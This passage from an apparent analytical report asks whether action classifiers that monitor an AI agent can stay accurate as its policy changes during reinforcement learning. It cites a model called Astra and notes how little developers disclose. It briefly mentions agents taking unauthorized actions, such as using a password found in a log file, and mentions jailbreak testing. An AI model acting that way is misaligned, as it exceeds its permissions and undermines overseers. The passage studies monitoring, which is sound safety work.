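These methods support the general idea of retraining a judge on the current policy's output while keeping some older data. They provide much less evidence about whether the result would be a good danger classifier, partly because wrong answers are much more common than dangerous actions. After reinforcement learning, the model in *DeepSeekMath* still got 12% of the problems wrong on the easier benchmark and 48% on the harder one. Training sampled 64 answers to each question, so there were plenty of new mistakes to train the reward model on. At Astra's rate of one serious flag per 1,600 coding tasks, only about 4% of 64-run batches would contain a flagged run.

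The labels were also easy to produce, because a rule compared each final answer with the known solution, much as a sensor detects a collision. There is no comparable rule for deciding whether an agent was entitled to use a password it found in a log file.

Finally, the training method used only relative scores. It subtracted the average score of the answers to the same question and divided by their standard deviation, so doubling every score would have changed nothing. The size of a danger penalty does matter, because doubling it can change which route an agent takes. A retrained reward model can therefore improve a policy without being calibrated, and its success is no evidence that a retrained danger classifier would give the right probabilities.

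### What developers disclose

Developers' documents from 2026 describe safeguards and test results in some detail, but they reveal little about how classifiers are kept accurate as a policy changes during training. The overview in OpenAI's system card attributes Astra's better behavior partly to changes in the grading used for reinforcement learning, but doesn't say whether anyone retrained the graders as the policy changed. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says a model with Astra's hacking abilities needs safeguards during development as well as before release, and that these must cover the model's own unauthorized actions. A classifier used for that purpose during training would have to stay accurate as the policy changed.

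OpenAI's safety overview describes a test routine that resembles part of the update procedure. The company checks Astra against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) from earlier test periods and also runs new automated attacks. However, this routine tests the model rather than a classifier that judges the model's actions.

No developer appears to have published how often it retrains an action classifier during a reinforcement-learning run, or how the classifier's recall changes between checkpoints. The AISI tests can't show how recall changes either, because the classifiers were off. Souly and colleagues expect that OpenAI's safeguards would have blocked much of what they saw, but they did not measure how much. To judge whether a classifier had kept up with the agent, an outsider would need the same measurements as for the warehouse robot, taken at each checkpoint, and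 to know who or what supplied the labels.
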